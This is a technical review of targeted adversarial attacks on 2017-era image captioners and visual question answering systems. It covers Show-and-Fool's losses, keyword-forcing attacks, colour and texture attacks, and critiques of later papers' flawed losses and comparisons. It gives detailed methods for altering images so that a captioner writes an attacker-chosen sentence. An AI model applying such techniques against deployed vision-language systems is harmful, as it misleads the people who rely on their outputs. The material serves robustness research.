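# Targeted adversarial attacks on image captioning and visual question answering before large vision-language models

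## What did image captioners and visual question answering systems look like in 2017, and what counts as attacking one?

An adversarial example is an image altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, to make a neural network give a wrong output. Most early research concerned image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed set. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, 2021) traces the discovery of adversarial examples to Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who in 2013 made a classifier label a photograph of a dog as an ostrich.

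From 2017, researchers applied adversarial attacks to systems that produce language about pictures. Image captioning systems write a sentence describing a picture, and visual question answering (VQA) systems answer a written question about one. An attacker of such a system can target more than a label. In one early experiment, a captioner correctly described a photograph of a red stop sign at the side of a road. After the researchers changed the photograph in a way that left it looking the same, the captioner wrote "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed", a sentence they had taken beforehand from the captions of other photographs.

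Two groups published the first such work within three months of each other. In September 2017, Xiaojun Xu and colleagues presented what they called the first extensive study of adversarial examples for VQA systems, in *Can you fool AI with adversarial examples on a visual Turing test?* In December, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017) attacked image captioning in *Attacking Visual Language Grounding with Adversarial Examples*, originally titled *Show-and-Fool* after their algorithm. To the best of their knowledge, they wrote, it was "the very first work" on adversarial examples for image captioning. Both claims can be true because they concern different tasks. The one precursor that Chen and colleagues discuss, a 2017 study by Shekhar and colleagues, swapped single words in captions and left the images unchanged. *Fooling Vision and Language Models Despite Localization and Attention Mechanism*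 (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2018), presented at the CVPR conference, reported attacks on two VQA systems and on a dense captioning model, which describes many regions of one image separately.

### The CNN-RNN captioner

Captioning systems around 2017 typically joined two networks. A convolutional neural network (CNN) passes small filters over an image in many layers to turn it into a list of numbers, called features. A recurrent neural network (RNN), which processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a memory forward, turns those features into words. The combination is called a CNN-RNN captioner.

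The clearest example is Show-and-Tell, a Google system that Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues introduced in *Show and Tell* (2014). They adapted its design from machine translation, where one RNN encoded a source sentence into a vector and another decoded that vector into the target language. They replaced the encoding RNN with a CNN already trained to classify images. *Image Captioning using Deep Neural Architectures* (2018) describes a later version that uses Inception-v3 as its CNN and adds a single layer to convert the CNN's output into the same kind of vector that represents words. In a second *Show and Tell* paper, Vinyals, Toshev and colleagues (2016) released an open-source implementation in TensorFlow. Chen and colleagues ran their main experiments on a pretrained TensorFlow version of this captioner, so they had all its weights.

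The captioner assigns a probability to a whole sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its words, each conditional on the image and on the words before it. In logarithms the product becomes a sum:

$$\log p(S \mid I) = \sum_{t} \log p(S_t \mid I, S_0, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

Here *I* is the image, *S* is the sentence and *S<sub>t</sub>* is its word at position *t*. The sentence starts with a special start word and ends with a special stop word.

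To generate a caption, the RNN takes in the image vector once, before any word, and then the start word. It then computes an unnormalized score, called a logit, for every word in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The decoder picks a word, feeds it back in as the next input, and repeats until it picks the stop word. The RNN in Show-and-Tell is a long short-term memory network (LSTM), whose memory cell has three gates. They control how much of the old memory to keep, how much of the new input to add and how much of the memory to output.

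Vinyals and colleagues also tried feeding in the image at every step and got worse results, because the network picked up noise in the image and overfitted. The single entry point helps an attacker, because controlling that one vector means controlling everything the decoder receives about the picture.

In training, the loss is the sum of the negative log probabilities of the correct words. When the LSTM predicts the fifth word of a caption, its inputs are the true first four words, even if it would have predicted different ones. This is called teacher forcing. Attackers use the same procedure, but they replace the true caption with their own sentence and adjust the image instead of the weights.

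At test time no true sentence is available, so the decoder has to search for a probable one. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word at each step. Beam search keeps the *k* best partial sentences, extends each by a word, and again keeps the best *k*. Vinyals and colleagues used a beam of 20 and found that greedy decoding lowered their BLEU, a caption score explained below, by about 2 points. If an attacker gives every word of a target sentence the top logit given the target words before it, greedy decoding must produce the target exactly. Beam search can still return another sentence whose first word was less likely but whose total probability is higher.

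### Captioners with attention

*Show, Attend and Tell*, by Kelvin Xu, Ba and colleagues, introduced a captioner, Show-Attend-and-Tell, whose decoder can use different parts of the image for each word. The model keeps a separate feature vector for each region of the image. Before generating a word, the decoder computes a set of weights over the regions, based on the caption so far, and uses them to form a new summary of the image. The word "dog" can then draw mainly on one region and "frisbee" on another. With soft attention, the summary is a weighted average of all the region vectors, which ordinary backpropagation can train. With hard attention, the decoder samples a single region according to the weights, and training needs a different objective, a variational lower bound.

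Show-and-Tell takes its image features from the CNN's last fully connected layer, which no longer has a spatial layout, while Show-Attend-and-Tell takes them from the last convolutional layer, which still has a grid. Researchers overlay the attention weights on the image as a heatmap, called an attention map, and read it as a rough indication of where the evidence for a word came from. Soft attention doesn't block gradient-based attacks, because the weighted average is differentiable from the word scores down to the pixels. Experiments are needed to determine whether it makes attacks harder in practice.

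### Visual question answering as a choice from a list

A VQA system of 2017 usually did not compose its answers. Its designers collected the *K* most frequent answers in the training data, typically 3,000 of them, and trained a classifier to choose among them:

$$f(I, Q) = \arg\max_i J_i(I, Q)$$

Here *Q* is the question and *J<sub>i</sub>* is the probability of the *i*-th answer on the list. Given a photograph and the question "What sport is this?", the system might return "baseball". It cannot return an answer that isn't on the list.

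Many of these systems also used attention, with weights that depended on both the question and the image, so two questions about the same photograph produced different attention maps. Xiaojun Xu and colleagues attacked two systems, MCB and N2NMN. MCB, which had won the 2016 VQA challenge, runs every question through the same network, while N2NMN predicts a layout of network modules for each question.

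This makes VQA much closer to ordinary classification than captioning is. An attacker has 3,000 possible targets for a given question, while a captioner with a 10,000-word vocabulary has 10<sup>40</sup> possible ten-word strings, most of them gibberish. Chen and colleagues point out that treating each caption as a class would create an enormous number of classes, possibly more than there are training images. It would also count two captions with the same meaning as different outcomes.

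Multimodal language models, which now do both jobs, have three parts. A vision encoder, usually pretrained, turns the image into a set of vectors, commonly one for each small patch. A connector, often only a layer or two, maps those vectors into the space that the language model uses for text. The language model then processes the image vectors and the user's words as one sequence and generates its reply one token at a time. The added layer in Show-and-Tell had much the same function as a connector, on a far smaller scale. The biggest difference is in the output. One model can caption, answer questions and follow instructions in free text, so an attacker can aim for replies outside any fixed list.

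### What an attacker wants, and what an attacker has

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong output. This is easy to check for a classifier but harder for a captioner, because a picture has many acceptable captions. For example, "A stop sign on the corner of a street" and "A red stop sign sitting on the side of a road" were both among the captioner's top three for the unaltered photograph. Someone therefore has to decide how different a caption must be to count as wrong. A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the particular output the attacker chose, which is a stricter and clearer criterion. In the VQA experiments, the attacker chooses a question and a desired answer, then alters only the image.

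The definition of an attack also specifies the attacker's access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients through it. In training, a gradient indicates how to change each weight to reduce the loss. The attacker instead keeps the weights fixed and computes how to change each pixel value. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't know the architecture or weights, though some such attacks query the model and use its outputs.

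An attacker without white-box access can optimize the image against a surrogate, a model the attacker can inspect, in the hope that the altered image will also fool the victim. If it does, the attack has transferred. Akhtar and colleagues define a surrogate more narrowly, as a model the attacker trains to copy the victim's predictions, but attackers of captioners have also used an independently built model of the same general kind. Transfer between captioners requires a looser standard of success. Two captioners often describe the same unaltered photograph in different words, so Chen and colleagues counted an image as transferable if the second captioner produced a sentence similar to the target.

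### The two attacks inherited from image classifiers

Nearly all the methods used on captioners and VQA systems descend from two attacks on classifiers. The simpler one is the iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM). Its ancestor, from Goodfellow and colleagues, takes a single step: compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image, keep only the sign for each pixel value, and move every value by the same small amount in that direction. Kurakin and colleagues repeated the step many times. In its targeted form the update is

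$$I_{i+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{\epsilon}\{\, I_i - \alpha\, \mathrm{sign}(\nabla_I\, \mathcal{J}(I_i, \tilde{\ell})) \,\}$$

where *ℓ̃* is the label the attacker wants, *J* is the model's loss for that label and *α* is the step size. The minus sign makes the target more probable at each step. The clipping operation then pulls back any pixel value that has moved more than *ε* from the original. Madry and colleagues later treated this as a case of projected gradient descent (PGD), the name under which most later papers use it.

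Carlini and Wagner's attack (C&W) looks for a small change, where I-FGSM spends a fixed allowance. It minimizes a sum of two terms:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lVert \delta \rVert + c \cdot f(I + \delta)$$

The change to the image is *δ*, and *f* is a function that falls to zero or below exactly when the model gives the target. The constant *c* sets the exchange rate between the terms. A large *c* makes success more likely and the change more visible. The usual choice of *f* is a margin loss on the logits, which for a target *t* is

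$$f = \max\{\, \max_{k \neq t} z_k - z_t,\; -\kappa \,\}$$

with *z<sub>k</sub>* the logit of output *k*. The loss falls as the target's logit catches up with its strongest rival and passes it. Once the target leads by *κ*, the loss goes flat and the optimizer can spend its effort on shrinking *δ*. The attack also has to keep every pixel value in its legal range. It does so by expressing each value as a hyperbolic tangent, which cannot leave the interval from −1 to 1.

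Chen and colleagues found that fooling the CNN usually did not fool the captioner built on it. They took 800 photographs that Inception-v3 classified correctly and used I-FGSM and C&W to make it assign each one a random wrong label. Both attacks succeeded every time. They then gave the altered photographs to Show-and-Tell and applied a lenient test, counting a caption as a success if it contained any word from the target label or from its broader categories up to five levels above. For example, "food" counted for broccoli. Only 34.5% of the I-FGSM images and 22.4% of the C&W images passed.

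Some of that shortfall may come from a mismatch between the classifier under attack and the captioner's CNN, since fine-tuning had changed the CNN weights in the captioners that Chen and colleagues trained. But the gap is large, and there is good reason to expect one. A classifier attack has to move the features only far enough to change the top label, while the decoder uses the whole feature vector, most of which may still describe the original scene. Attacking the captioner therefore means including its output words in the loss, as Chen and colleagues did in their own method.

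### Scoring a forced caption

Exact match counts an attack as a success only if the caption matches the target word for word. BLEU measures the share of a caption's words and short word sequences that also occur in a reference caption. BLEU-1 uses only single words, while BLEU-4 takes the geometric mean of the shares for sequences of one, two, three and four words. METEOR aligns the two sentences word by word, accepting shared stems and synonyms as well as identical words. It then combines the share of the caption that matches with the share of the reference that is covered.

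If the target is "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed" and the captioner writes "sitting" for "laying", exact match counts the attack as a failure, though most people would call it a success. Nine of the ten words agree, so BLEU-1 is 0.90, and BLEU-2 is about 0.84. Because BLEU measures shared wording, a caption with "polar" in place of "teddy" gets the same two scores, even though it describes a live animal instead of a toy. For comparison, Vinyals and colleagues put human performance on the Pascal dataset at a BLEU-1 of around 69 (0.69 on the scale used here), well short of the maximum.

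### How large is a perturbation?

The size of the change matters as much as the success rate, since an attacker who can change the image without limit can get any caption. Papers measure this size in at least three ways. One is the Euclidean norm, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Another is the root-mean-square (RMS) change, which divides that norm by the square root of the number of values so that images of different sizes can be compared. The third is the largest change to any single value.

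Chen and colleagues report an average norm of 2.213 for successful attacks with a full target sentence, on images whose values run from −1 to 1. Inception-v3 normally takes images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 values. Dividing 2.213 by the square root of 268,203 gives an RMS change of about 0.00427. The interval from −1 to 1 covers the 255 steps of an ordinary image file, so one unit equals 127.5 grey levels and the RMS change is about 0.54 of a grey level.

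| Reported figure | What it is | In grey levels out of 255 |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of 2.213 (Chen and colleagues) | Average size reached | 0.54 RMS |
| RMS of 20 (Xu and colleagues) | Upper limit | 20 RMS |
| Largest change of 8 | Upper limit, common in later work | At most 8 RMS |

The limit of 20 is nearly 37 times the 0.54, but this is not evidence that VQA systems were harder to fool, because the two figures are different kinds of quantity. Chen and colleagues minimized the size of the change throughout, while the method of Xiaojun Xu and colleagues does nothing to shrink a change that is already safely within the limit. Xu and colleagues report that their altered images had an average distance below 10.

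A limit of 8 on the largest change also caps the RMS change at 8, which an image reaches only if every value moves by the full amount. But a small RMS change can still include a large change to a single value. A norm of 2.213 would be enough to take one colour value of one pixel from its minimum to its maximum, which requires a norm of only 2. Saving the image can also erase part of a change of half a grey level, because ordinary image files store only whole levels and the values must be rounded.

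The scale of the pixel values is the easiest thing to get wrong. In the test on the CNN alone, Chen and colleagues let I-FGSM change each pixel value by at most 0.3. That is about 38 grey levels on a scale from −1 to 1, but would be about 77 on the equally common scale from 0 to 1.

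## How is an image altered so that a captioner writes a chosen sentence?

Because fooling the CNN alone rarely fooled the captioner, Chen and colleagues built their attack around the words that the decoder produces. Their algorithm, Show-and-Fool, looks for a small change *δ* to an image *I* by solving

$$\min_{\delta}\; c \cdot \mathrm{loss}(I+\delta) + \lVert \delta \rVert_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad I+\delta \in [-1,1]^n$$

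where *n* is the number of pixel values. This is the C&W attack with a squared norm and with a loss that covers a whole sentence, and *c* again sets the exchange rate between the two terms.

Chen and colleagues removed the constraint with the same change of variables that Carlini and Wagner had used:

$$y = \mathrm{arctanh}(I), \qquad w = \mathrm{arctanh}(I+\delta) - y$$

The altered image is then tanh(*w* + *y*), and the optimizer can search over *w* freely:

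$$\min_{w}\; c \cdot \mathrm{loss}(\tanh(w+y)) + \lVert \tanh(w+y) - \tanh(y) \rVert_2^2$$

As a side effect, equal steps in *w* change pixels by different amounts. For a pixel value of 0.6, *y* is 0.693, and adding 0.01 to *w* changes the value by about 0.0064, or 0.8 of a grey level. For a nearly white value of 0.99, the same step changes it by only 0.0002, or 0.03 of a grey level. Very bright and very dark areas therefore change more slowly.

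### Two losses for a sentence

Let the target sentence be *S* = (*S*<sub>1</sub>, …, *S<sub>N</sub>*), where *S*<sub>1</sub> is the start word and *S<sub>N</sub>* is the stop word. If the captioner always returned its most probable sentence, the attack would succeed exactly when the altered image made *S* more probable than every other sentence. There are too many possible sentences to check this directly, so Chen and colleagues proposed two losses instead.

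The first is the negative log probability of the target:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{log-prob}} = -\sum_{t=2}^{N} \log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1})$$

This is the captioner's training loss, applied to the attacker's sentence. The attacker can optimize it by using teacher forcing, which feeds the decoder the words of the target sentence instead of the words it picks itself. Those picks would block the gradient, because a tiny change to a pixel either leaves the chosen word unchanged or switches it abruptly. Without them, every step from the pixels to the logits is differentiable, and one pass through the network gives the logits for all positions.

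The second loss applies the C&W margin to each word:

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{margin}} = \sum_{t=2}^{N-1} \max\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq S_t} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(S_t)}\}$$

Here *z<sub>t</sub>*<sup>(*k*)</sup> is the logit of word *k* at position *t*, again with the target's earlier words as inputs. The constant *κ*, which Chen and colleagues write as *ε*, is the minimum amount by which each target word's logit must exceed the logit of every other word. They set it to 1 in their main experiments.

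A toy captioner with five words shows how the loss behaves. The target is "a dog runs", and the attack is partway through:

| | First word | Second word, after "a" | Third word, after "a dog" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "a" | 5.0 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Logit of "dog" | 2.0 | 3.0 | −0.5 |
| Logit of "cat" | 2.5 | 3.4 | 0.0 |
| Logit of "runs" | 0.0 | 0.5 | 2.6 |
| Logit of the stop word | −1.0 | 0.0 | 2.2 |
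| Target word | a | dog | runs |
| Strongest rival minus target | −2.5 | 0.4 | −0.4 |
| Term in the loss, with *κ* = 1 | −1.0 | 0.4 | −0.4 |

The first word leads by 2.5, more than the required 1, so its term is at the floor of −1 and has no gradient. At the second position "cat" is still ahead of "dog", and the gradient raises the logit of "dog" and lowers that of "cat". The third word, "runs", already leads, but by less than 1, so the optimizer keeps widening its lead over the stop word. The three terms add up to −1.0, yet this captioner would still write "a cat", so a negative total doesn't prove that the attack has succeeded. Only a total below −2 would guarantee that all three terms are negative.

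With the same numbers, the target words have probabilities of 0.88, 0.38 and 0.54. The log-probability loss keeps pushing up the logits of all three, including the first, because its gradient with respect to a target logit is −(1 − *p*), where *p* is that word's probability. This gradient is −0.12 for "a" and −0.62 for "dog". The margin loss's gradient has a constant size of 1 until the word leads by the full margin, then drops to zero.

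### Why a lead at every position forces the sentence

Both losses use the target's earlier words as the decoder's inputs, but at test time the inputs are the words the decoder has already chosen. With greedy decoding, this difference disappears once every target word has the highest logit at its position, because by induction the decoder then chooses each target word in turn.

Greedy decoding and the loss calculation both start with the image vector and the start word, so their first logits are identical. The first target word has the top logit, so the decoder picks it. If the decoder has picked the target's words up to position *t* − 1, its inputs so far match those in the loss calculation. Because the network is deterministic, its memory and logits also match, and it picks *S<sub>t</sub>*. Repeating this step shows that the decoder writes the whole target sentence.

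The argument also requires the stop word to have the top logit after the last word of the sentence. The log-probability loss includes the stop word, since its sum runs to *N*. The margin loss as printed runs only to *N* − 1, so it omits the stop word, and a decoder could write "a dog runs" and then keep adding words. It is unclear whether Chen and colleagues' code has the same gap, because the paper's supplement doesn't discuss it and the guide published with the code refers readers to the paper for the exact losses.

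In most cases the gap should matter little, because the captioner treats the full stop as a word and nearly always ends the caption after it. The outcome is less certain for a target without a full stop. In one of the supplement's examples, the altered photograph of an elephant beside a wooden fence produced the target, "A black and white photo of a group of people", and the second-ranked caption was the same sentence with a full stop. But the gap can't have inflated the reported success rate, because under exact match a caption that continues past the target counts as a failure.

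The induction fails under beam search, even if every target word has its full lead. For example, a decoder that keeps the two best partial sentences can miss the target "a dog runs", here with a larger vocabulary than before. The first word is "a" with probability 0.60 or "two" with probability 0.22. "Dog" then follows "a" with probability 0.30, and "runs" follows "a dog" with probability 0.30. At each of these two steps, seven other words have probability 0.10 each. A lead of one logit makes a word about 2.72 times as probable as its rival, and all three target words exceed that ratio, so the margin loss is at its minimum. But "dogs" follows "two", and "run" follows "two dogs", with probability 0.90 each. The decoder therefore returns "two dogs run", which has a total probability of about 0.178, compared with 0.054 for the target.

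| Words so far | Probability of the target's opening | Probability of the rival's opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | "a": 0.60 | "two": 0.22 |
| 2 | "a dog": 0.18 | "two dogs": 0.198 |
| 3 | "a dog runs": 0.054 | "two dogs run": 0.178 |

If the model then ends both sentences with probability 1, greedy decoding returns "a dog runs" and beam search returns "two dogs run". The margin loss cannot correct this because it compares possible next words only after the opening words of the target sentence, so it never compares the words that could follow "two".

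If the log-probability loss falls below the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, any beam search that ranks sentences by total probability is guaranteed to output the target. The target then has a probability above one half, and so does each opening of it, which keeps it ahead of everything else in the beam at every length. This condition is demanding, since a ten-word sentence needs an average probability of more than 0.93 per word, even if the end-of-sentence token is certain.

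Chen and colleagues print the captioner's top three captions for each example, and their code has a setting for beam size, so their tests appear to have used beam search. The margin loss gives no guarantee for beam search.

### The softmax normalizer

In deriving the margin loss, Chen and colleagues took a step that later researchers rejected. By the definition of softmax, a word's log probability is its logit minus the logarithm of a normalizer, the sum of all the exponentials:

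$$\log P(S_t \mid I+\delta, S_1, \dots, S_{t-1}) = z_t^{(S_t)} - \log \sum_{k} \exp(z_t^{(k)})$$

They treated the second term, the normalizer, as a constant and concluded that the most probable sentence is the one with the largest sum of logits. Yan Xu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Exact Adversarial Attack to Image Captioning via Structured Output Learning with Latent Variables*, objected that the normalizer depends on the perturbation. Any change to the image can change every logit used to compute the normalizer.

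An attack that simply maximizes the target word's logit can make that word less likely, because the word's probability also depends on the logits of its rivals. Suppose the target word is "dog", with a logit of 3.0, and its only serious rival is "cat", with 3.4. The probability of "dog" is 0.40. If a change to the image raises the logits to 5 for "dog" and 7 for "cat", the attack's objective improves by 2, but the probability of "dog" drops to 0.12. If a different change leaves "dog" at 3.0 and lowers "cat" to 1.0, the probability of "dog" rises to 0.88, but the objective does not improve. Adding the same amount to every logit improves the objective by that amount, however large, without changing any probability.

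The margin loss avoids this problem because it subtracts one logit from the other, which cancels anything added to both. In the two cases above, the rival's lead moves in the right direction each time, from 0.4 to 2 and from 0.4 to −2. With the image and the earlier words fixed, every candidate for the next word has the same normalizer, so the logits are enough to compare candidates. But two different sentences have different earlier words and thus different normalizers, so the claim about the largest sum fails for whole sentences even on an unaltered image.

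The criticism applies to the version that maximizes logits, which Yan Xu and colleagues also tested and found less successful than the margin loss. It doesn't affect the results Chen and colleagues reported, because those used the margin and log-probability losses.

Yan Xu and colleagues raised a second objection, that the margin at each position depends on the target's previous word instead of the word the model would have inferred there. By the induction above, this doesn't matter for greedy decoding, but it is a limitation for beam search, as in the "two dogs run" example. Their alternative compares the target with the strongest rival caption as a whole. But they search for that rival one word at a time, so in the example they would start with "a" and also miss "two dogs run".

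### Running the attack on 1,000 photographs

Chen and colleagues took 1,000 random images from the validation set of MSCOCO, a Microsoft collection of everyday photographs with human-written captions. For each image, the target was the sentence the captioner had produced for another random photograph. An attack succeeded only if the captioner's new sentence matched the target exactly.

For a given *c*, they minimized the objective with 1,000 steps of Adam, a form of gradient descent that adapts the step size for each variable, at a learning rate of 0.005. They then adjusted *c* over five rounds. It starts at 1 and grows tenfold after each failure. Once an attack succeeds, the search goes back to look for a smaller value that also works. For example, if *c* fails at 1 and 10 and succeeds at 100, the next value is 55, halfway between the last failure and the success. If 55 works, the fifth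 and last value is 32.5, and if it doesn't, 77.5. (The paper's wording of this rule has the largest and smallest values the wrong way round, which would not narrow the range.)

A thousand steps took about 38 seconds on one Nvidia GTX 1080 Ti, a gaming graphics card. An image takes a little over three minutes if all five rounds run to the end.

The attack succeeded 95.8% of the time with the margin loss and 95.4% with the log-probability loss, whose perturbations had a 16% smaller norm on average (1.858 against 2.213). In one success, a photograph of a man holding a tennis racquet on a court got the caption "A woman brushing her teeth in a bathroom". The captioner's second and third choices were variants of the same sentence, one of them ending "in front of a bathroom mirror". The attack had not optimized for these variants, so they suggest that the altered image gave the decoder something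 close to the features of a real bathroom scene, rather than a signal that triggers one exact string of words.

Chen and colleagues still recommend the margin loss for testing other captioners, because the derivative of a softmax probability with respect to its own logit is *p*(1 − *p*), which approaches 0 when *p* is close to 0 or 1. A defence called defensive distillation relies on this by training a network to produce probabilities near those extremes. The problem affects a loss on the probability itself. The gradient of the log probability is 1 − *p*, which is close to 1 when the target word is very improbable, so in exact arithmetic the attacker still has a strong gradient. A program that computes the probability before taking the logarithm can lose that gradient if *p* is so small that it is rounded to zero.

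The attack failed on 4.2% of the images with the margin loss and on 4.6% with the log-probability loss. Chen and colleagues compared the target with the top five captions for each failed image, at every value of *c* they had tried:

| *c* | Margin loss: norm | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 | Log-probability loss: norm | BLEU-1 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.726 | 0.567 | 0.252 | 1.503 | 0.650 | 0.354 |
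| 10 | 3.400 | 0.725 | 0.415 | 2.637 | 0.792 | 0.515 |
| 100 | 7.690 | 0.679 | 0.361 | 5.085 | 0.775 | 0.485 |
| 1,000 | 16.03 | 0.701 | 0.402 | 11.15 | 0.802 | 0.542 |
| 10,000 | 23.31 | 0.723 | 0.417 | 19.69 | 0.800 | 0.531 |

From *c* = 10 upwards, the failed captions share roughly 70 to 80% of their words with the target, so most of these attacks came close. Each comparison used five captions, so the top caption alone may have been somewhat further off. With the margin loss, raising *c* from 10 to 10,000 made the norm of the change almost seven times larger but brought the captions no closer to the target, so the size of the change was not the obstacle. Some of the failures may be cases like "two dogs run", where the target has its lead at every position but a similar sentence has a higher total probability.

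### Changing colour and texture instead of adding noise

Show-and-Fool keeps its changes invisible by making them small. In *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation*, Bhattad, Chong and colleagues (2019) allowed changes of any size but tried to keep the image looking natural. They developed two attacks for classifiers and then applied both to a captioner.

The colour attack uses a pretrained network that colours black-and-white photographs. The network takes the lightness of each pixel, some hints about the correct colours and a mask that marks where the hints apply. The attacker keeps the network's weights fixed and optimizes the hints and the mask until the recoloured photograph produces the target output. Because the network has learned to colour objects plausibly and within their outlines, the changes are large but smooth. When Bhattad and colleagues optimized the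 network's weights instead, the colours became unrealistic. In one case a grey road turned blue, and a classifier labelled the car on it as a tench, a kind of fish.

The texture attack changes the pixels directly. Its loss has one term for the target output and another for texture. The texture term compares the photograph with a second image, using correlations between features in neighbouring layers of a CNN, and reducing it gives the photograph some of the second image's surface pattern. If the target word were "dog", the second image would be the dog photograph whose features are closest to those of the original.

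Bhattad and colleagues attacked a captioner that generates words with convolutions instead of an RNN. They tried to change exactly one word of the caption and keep the rest. They consider this harder than replacing the whole caption, and they present it as a proof of concept. For captioning, the loss term for the target output is the sum of one cross-entropy per word, which is again the log-probability loss. Their illustrated examples turn the second word into "dog".

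Their measurements of visibility and durability come from attacks on classifiers. After JPEG compression at quality 75, 52% of the images from one version of the colour attack still fooled the classifier, compared with 11.5% of the C&W images. But that version was also easier to spot. Amazon Mechanical Turk workers saw an altered image next to its original for three seconds and chose the more realistic one. They picked the recoloured image 42.7% of the time and the C&W image 49.7% of the time, where 50% would mean they could not tell the difference. These results don't show whether a forced caption would survive compression equally well, since that depends on every word of the sentence.

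### A loss with complex numbers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Fooled by Imagination*, kept the small perturbation but changed the loss. They ran a second image, whose caption served as the target, through Show-and-Tell and took the captioner's internal vectors just before its final layer. They then multiplied these vectors by the imaginary unit *i*, arguing that complex numbers offer an extra dimension in which to hide the perturbation. The natural alternative would have been feature matching, which alters the first image until its vectors resemble those of the second.

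The algebra in their paper doesn't support this. Write *a* for a feature of the image under attack and *b* for the corresponding feature of the target image. Their loss is the size of the complex number (*bi* − *a*)², which works out as

$$\sqrt{(a^2 - b^2)^2 + 4a^2b^2} = a^2 + b^2$$

The target's *b* is fixed, so this loss falls only when *a* shrinks towards zero, whatever the target is. If *a* is 2 and *b* is 3, the loss is 13. Moving *a* to 3, a perfect match, raises the loss to 18, while moving it to 0 lowers the loss to 9. Ordinary feature matching uses (*a* − *b*)², which contains the cross term −2*ab* and falls to zero when the features match. The loss as printed therefore cannot move an image towards a chosen caption. If the attack worked as reported, the program must have used a different loss.

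Zhang and colleagues report a BLEU-1 of 0.913 and a BLEU-4 of 0.801 for their captions, against 0.723 and 0.417 for Show-and-Fool. But the Show-and-Fool scores, including those for BLEU-2 and BLEU-3, are identical to the ones Chen and colleagues printed for their failed images at *c* = 10,000. Those scores exclude the 95.8% of attacks that reproduced the target exactly, each of which would score 1. Including them would raise Show-and-Fool's averages to about 0.99 for BLEU-1 and 0.98 for BLEU-4, both higher than the new method's. The two papers also attacked different versions of the captioner, one with VGG-16 as its CNN and the other with Inception-v3. The comparison is therefore no evidence that complex numbers improve the attack.

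### From images to video

Adari, Garcia and Butler (2019), in *Adversarial Video Captioning*, extended Show-and-Fool to a model that captions videos. The attacker has to alter a stream of frames while keeping playback looking normal, which they report doing without a heavy loss of quality. As far as they knew, this was the first successful targeted attack on a video captioner.

The forced captions reached a cosine similarity of up to 0.981 with the target sentence. Cosine similarity represents two sentences as vectors and measures how closely their directions agree, with 1 as the maximum. The figure isn't comparable with Show-and-Fool's 95.8% rate of exact matches, because it is a best case rather than an average and two sentences can score highly without matching word for word.

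## How can an attacker dictate only some of the words?

An attacker may only need a caption to mention a dog, whatever else it says. Chen and colleagues tested such an attack on Show-and-Tell alongside their full-sentence attack, forcing chosen keywords to appear anywhere in the caption. In 2019 Yan Xu and colleagues forced words at chosen positions, and in 2020 another group removed words. In these partial-caption attacks, the attacker has no complete sentence to feed into the decoder, so much of the method consists of finding a substitute.

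### Forcing keywords anywhere in the caption

For keywords *K*<sub>1</sub>, …, *K<sub>M</sub>*, Chen and colleagues minimized

$$\mathrm{loss}_{\text{keyword}} = \sum_{j=1}^{M} \min_{t}\, \max\{-\kappa,\; \max_{k \neq K_j} z_t^{(k)} - z_t^{(K_j)}\}$$

The inner part is the margin term from the full-sentence attack, applied to a keyword at position *t*. The minimum selects the position where the keyword is closest to the required lead, so the optimizer works on the keyword only at that position.

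The logits at each position depend on the words before it, and the attacker doesn't know what those words will be. Chen and colleagues first used the caption of the unaltered photograph as the decoder's input. After every five optimization steps, they ran the captioner on the altered image and replaced the input with the new caption. If the original caption is "A cake that is sitting on a table" and the new one has "dog" in place of "cake", the next five steps use a caption that begins "A dog".

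The loss can also get stuck when two keywords compete for the same position. Suppose that at the second position "dog" has a logit of 6.0, "cat" has 5.8, and no other word comes close. The term for "dog" is −0.2 and the term for "cat" is 0.2. Their sum stays at zero after any small change to the two logits, so the gradient vanishes. The loss is low even though only one of the two keywords can appear at that position.

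Chen and colleagues solved this with a gate. If one keyword already has the top logit at a position, the gate replaces every other keyword's term there with a constant far larger than any ordinary logit. In the example, the minimum for "cat" then moves to its next best position. If "cat" has a logit of 2.0 at the fifth position and the leading word there has 4.5, the term for "cat" becomes 2.5, and the optimizer starts raising the logit of "cat" there while it secures "dog" at the second position.

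Chen and colleagues tested this attack on the same captioner and the same number of photographs as the full-sentence attack. They took the keywords from the caption of another randomly chosen photograph, keeping only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and counted a success only if the new caption contained every keyword.

| Target | Margin loss: success | Norm | Log-probability loss: success | Norm |
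|---|---|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.589 | 99.2% | 1.311 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.363 | 96.9% | 2.023 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.626 | 95.7% | 2.120 |
| Complete caption | 95.8% | 2.213 | 95.4% | 1.858 |

Forcing two or three keywords into a caption required a larger change to the image than forcing a complete sentence, even though keywords leave the rest of the caption open. A likely reason is that a complete target sentence keeps the decoder's inputs fixed throughout optimization, while the keyword attack must also find a sentence that contains the keywords, so the inputs can change every five steps.

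One attack used the keywords "dog", "cat" and "frisbee" and made the captioner describe a photograph of a cake as "A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee". Another used "meat", "white" and "topped" and made it describe a photograph of a street clock as "A white plate topped with broccoli and meat". The captioner added the words "plate" and "broccoli", presumably because they often occur with those keywords in its training captions.

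When the three-keyword attack with the margin loss failed, the caption usually still contained some of the keywords. It contained an average of 1.07 at *c* = 1 and 1.59 at *c* = 10,000, but the average norm rose from 2.49 to 29.37. These averages probably come from only 29 images, because all the percentages that Chen and colleagues report for the failures are multiples of 1/29. However, a 4.0% failure rate on 1,000 images would mean 40 failures.

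### Forcing words at chosen positions

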